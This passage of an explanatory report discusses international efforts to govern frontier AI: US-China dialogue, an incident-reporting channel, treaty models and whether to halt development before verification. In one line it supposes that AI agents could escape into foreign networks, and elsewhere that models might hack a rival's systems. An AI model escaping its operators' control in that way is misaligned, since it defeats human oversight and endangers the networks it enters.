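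Aguirre, who runs the institute, welcomed all this but wanted governments to act on it. Among other measures, he proposed that every country license frontier development, stop work on recursive self-improvement and bar companies that ignore basic safety requirements from its market. Countries could impose the market ban without waiting for the United States or China, and it resembles the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. It would work only if the market was large enough that a frontier company would not want to lose access to it.

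Talks on autonomous weapons show how slowly the UN can move. Governments began discussing these weapons in 2013 under a 1980 convention on especially harmful arms. In September 2026, ministers at a forum in New York were still calling for governments to start negotiating a binding agreement. The United States and Russia have long opposed such an agreement.

The convention works by consensus, so one government can hold up the rest. If talks on frontier AI took 13 years to reach the same point, they would get there in 2039, a year before superintelligence arrives even under Plan A.

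### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have moved faster, though not towards a pause. Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the two governments announced eight results. The seventh, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a communication channel for AI incidents. Before the summit, economic officials had discussed early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

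The two official texts, both in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House version has "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese version has "AI". The difference would matter a great deal in a treaty, because most proposals would ban superintelligence but not ordinary AI.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the test ban. Their 1971 agreement may be a closer model. It required each side to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to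 a nuclear explosion. It also required advance notice of some missile launches. An AI version might require notice of agents that escape into foreign networks and of plans for very large training runs.

The channel seems to have taken a while to set up. On 11 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still hoping to build one with China and to exchange standards for testing models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The first exchange under the new dialogue was due that month, and a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled on 24 November. In that article Gilad Abiri, a law scholar, suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

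Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said that he would not allow strong regulation. Bessent described a more definite result, an agreement between the two leaders that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between the two countries, which covered only nuclear weapons.

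Competition continued. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese companies can rent. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. AsiaOne reports that he saw no conflict between this and the agreement on military use. He is right about that agreement, because keeping a person in the chain of command does not slow anyone's research. But a pause would stop the competition he wants to win.

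China's public position is more favourable to international rules. At the White House in September, Xi called for AI to remain under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026), and he did so again in Shenzhen (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose an international institution for AI. An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that a treaty should establish this institution and give it the power to monitor compliance and harmonise safety standards.

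China's statements are better evidence that it would join talks than that it would accept a halt. A government can support human control of AI and a new institution without agreeing to stop training. The proposed institution would also help spread the technology, which suits a country that is behind.

### Routes to an AI treaty

PauseAI proposes that world leaders hold a summit with the main goal of a treaty that every UN member would sign. The group pointed to the series of AI safety summits that Britain began in 2023, but later summits have not moved toward a treaty. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding declaration. Asking every country to sign at the start also risks the kind of delay that has held up the weapons talks. The Montreal Protocol began with far fewer countries, and the others joined later.

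Scher and colleagues describe a slower path in six stages, starting with the United States and China. They call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

| Stage | What would happen | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | Both leaders rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with it. Both countries begin tracking chips and studying verification. | The leaders have agreed on human involvement in major military decisions |
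| 2. Communication | Officials open secure channels, exchange yearly confidential reports on their most important systems and give notice of large training runs | The governments have agreed on an incident channel |
| 3. Commitments | The two countries negotiate limits and test ways of monitoring chips | No public negotiations on limits |
| 4. Agreement | The limits take effect | Not begun |
| 5. Preparation | Researchers and governments work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power | Some research, without a halt |
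| 6. Superintelligence | Developers build it with the solutions they have found | Not begun |

The yearly reports in the second stage would list each system's purpose and abilities, the hardware it runs on, and the location and size of data centres. They would leave out the models and the methods behind them. Each government could check part of the other's report against satellite images and sales records, and so learn whether the other is telling the truth before anything important depends on its honesty.

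By December 2026 the two countries had taken one step from each of the first two stages. Both steps require little of either country, and neither gives one side much information about the other's chips. The promise about cyberattacks would require more, and it would be hard to make while each country suspects the other's models of hacking its networks.

Other proposals put the legal commitment first. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty that would ban development above a set amount of computation. The ban would come before the enforcement agency, which members would negotiate under the treaty. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals made since 2023 and recommend a conditional treaty. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a compute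 threshold, and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models and would need both the United States and China, according to their summary, *New AI safety treaty paper out*.

Under a conditional treaty, governments would reverse the usual order by agreeing first and halting later, if at all. They might find it easier to sign, since nobody would stop work on the first day. But a military would have to let foreign-backed auditors examine its most advanced systems, and each pause would depend on the institutes agreeing on what counts as unacceptable.

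In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) consider a framework convention, the kind of treaty governments used to protect the ozone layer. Governments would first accept general obligations and then add protocols with specific rules. This lets talks begin before anyone knows where the limits should be. The risk is that governments sign the general part and never agree on a protocol.

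### Forms short of a treaty

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent international legal work to regulate AI. Harold Koh is a former chief lawyer of the US State Department. International law offers several forms of agreement, and some take much less time than a treaty.

| Form | Earlier example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
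|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel announcements | The test moratorium of 1958 | Leaders can make them within days | Either side can resume without notice |
| Political agreement | The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 | It can include detailed inspections without a vote to ratify it | A new leader can abandon it |
| Framework convention | The Vienna Convention of 1985 | Talks can start before the limits are clear | The limits may come too late |
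| Treaty with specific limits | The Partial Test Ban Treaty | It is hardest to abandon | It needs ratification |

In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Partial Test Ban Treaty passed by 80 votes to 19, but in 1999 a treaty banning all nuclear tests did not win even a simple majority. A president who wanted an AI pause could get one sooner through an announcement or a political agreement.

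Parallel announcements sometimes achieve a great deal. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspectors. But the Cold War was ending and neither side wanted the weapons much any more, whereas the leading AI companies and governments very much want their next models.

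### Whether to halt first or verify first

In two Just Security articles, law professors Martin and Kelly argue that a joint halt is possible. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* adds that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If both claims are right, the remaining question is what order to take the steps in.

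People who want the halt first argue that each month of talks brings stronger models, more chips and more countries that can build them. Plan A follows this order and begins with a complete stop because that is the easiest rule to check. The test moratorium shows that rivals can stop before they have agreed on a treaty, or even on inspectors.

The nuclear powers could stop testing without inspectors because seismometers and air samples would reveal most large tests within days. A training run inside a data centre leaves no such trace for a foreign government to measure. Secret training is more like the Soviet germ weapons programme, which went on for almost two decades under a treaty that banned it. A government therefore has good reason to ask for inspectors before it pauses.

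A longer halt needs more verification. Suppose China is six months behind the United States and both countries promise a two-month halt that nobody checks. The American lead might shrink to four months if China cheats, or grow to eight if the United States does. Either result would anger the other side but probably wouldn't be decisive. If the halt lasted a year, cheating could wipe out the lead, so an American president would be unlikely to accept it on trust.

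Two months is much too little time to negotiate a treaty from scratch. The test ban took 57 months from the opening of talks to signature, and the Montreal Protocol came 30 months after the Vienna Convention. In Gan's illustrative example, a joint pause stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. A halt that began before the talks would probably collapse before the talks ended, as the test moratorium did.

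Governments therefore have reason to do most of the negotiating and the work on verification while development continues. They could then halt near the end of negotiations, as Kennedy did eight weeks before the three governments signed. This halt would show that each side was serious and would not have to last long before inspectors took over.

Verification may never seem good enough. Between 1958 and 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over the number of inspections until they gave up on banning underground nuclear tests. Opponents of a ban could always demand one more visit or one more monitoring station. The same could happen with AI, because no method yet rules out small hidden projects. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, warns that agreements on advanced AI could run into trouble over intrusive monitoring even if governments began talks in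 good faith after a crisis.

Negotiators could reduce this risk by fixing in advance how much certainty they need. For example, they might accept inspections that would probably catch a large secret training run within three months, even if a small one could escape notice. The limits would cover large runs first and extend to smaller ones as inspection methods improved. The test ban worked similarly, but the extension to underground tests took 33 years to negotiate.

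A serious accident could change the order. After an attack much worse than the one on Hugging Face, governments might stop training within days, whether or not inspectors were ready. They would get far more from the halt if they had already agreed on what to declare, whom to call and which data centres to open to inspectors. The United States and China could rehearse some of this now, for instance by letting each other's inspectors count the chips at one site in each country. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
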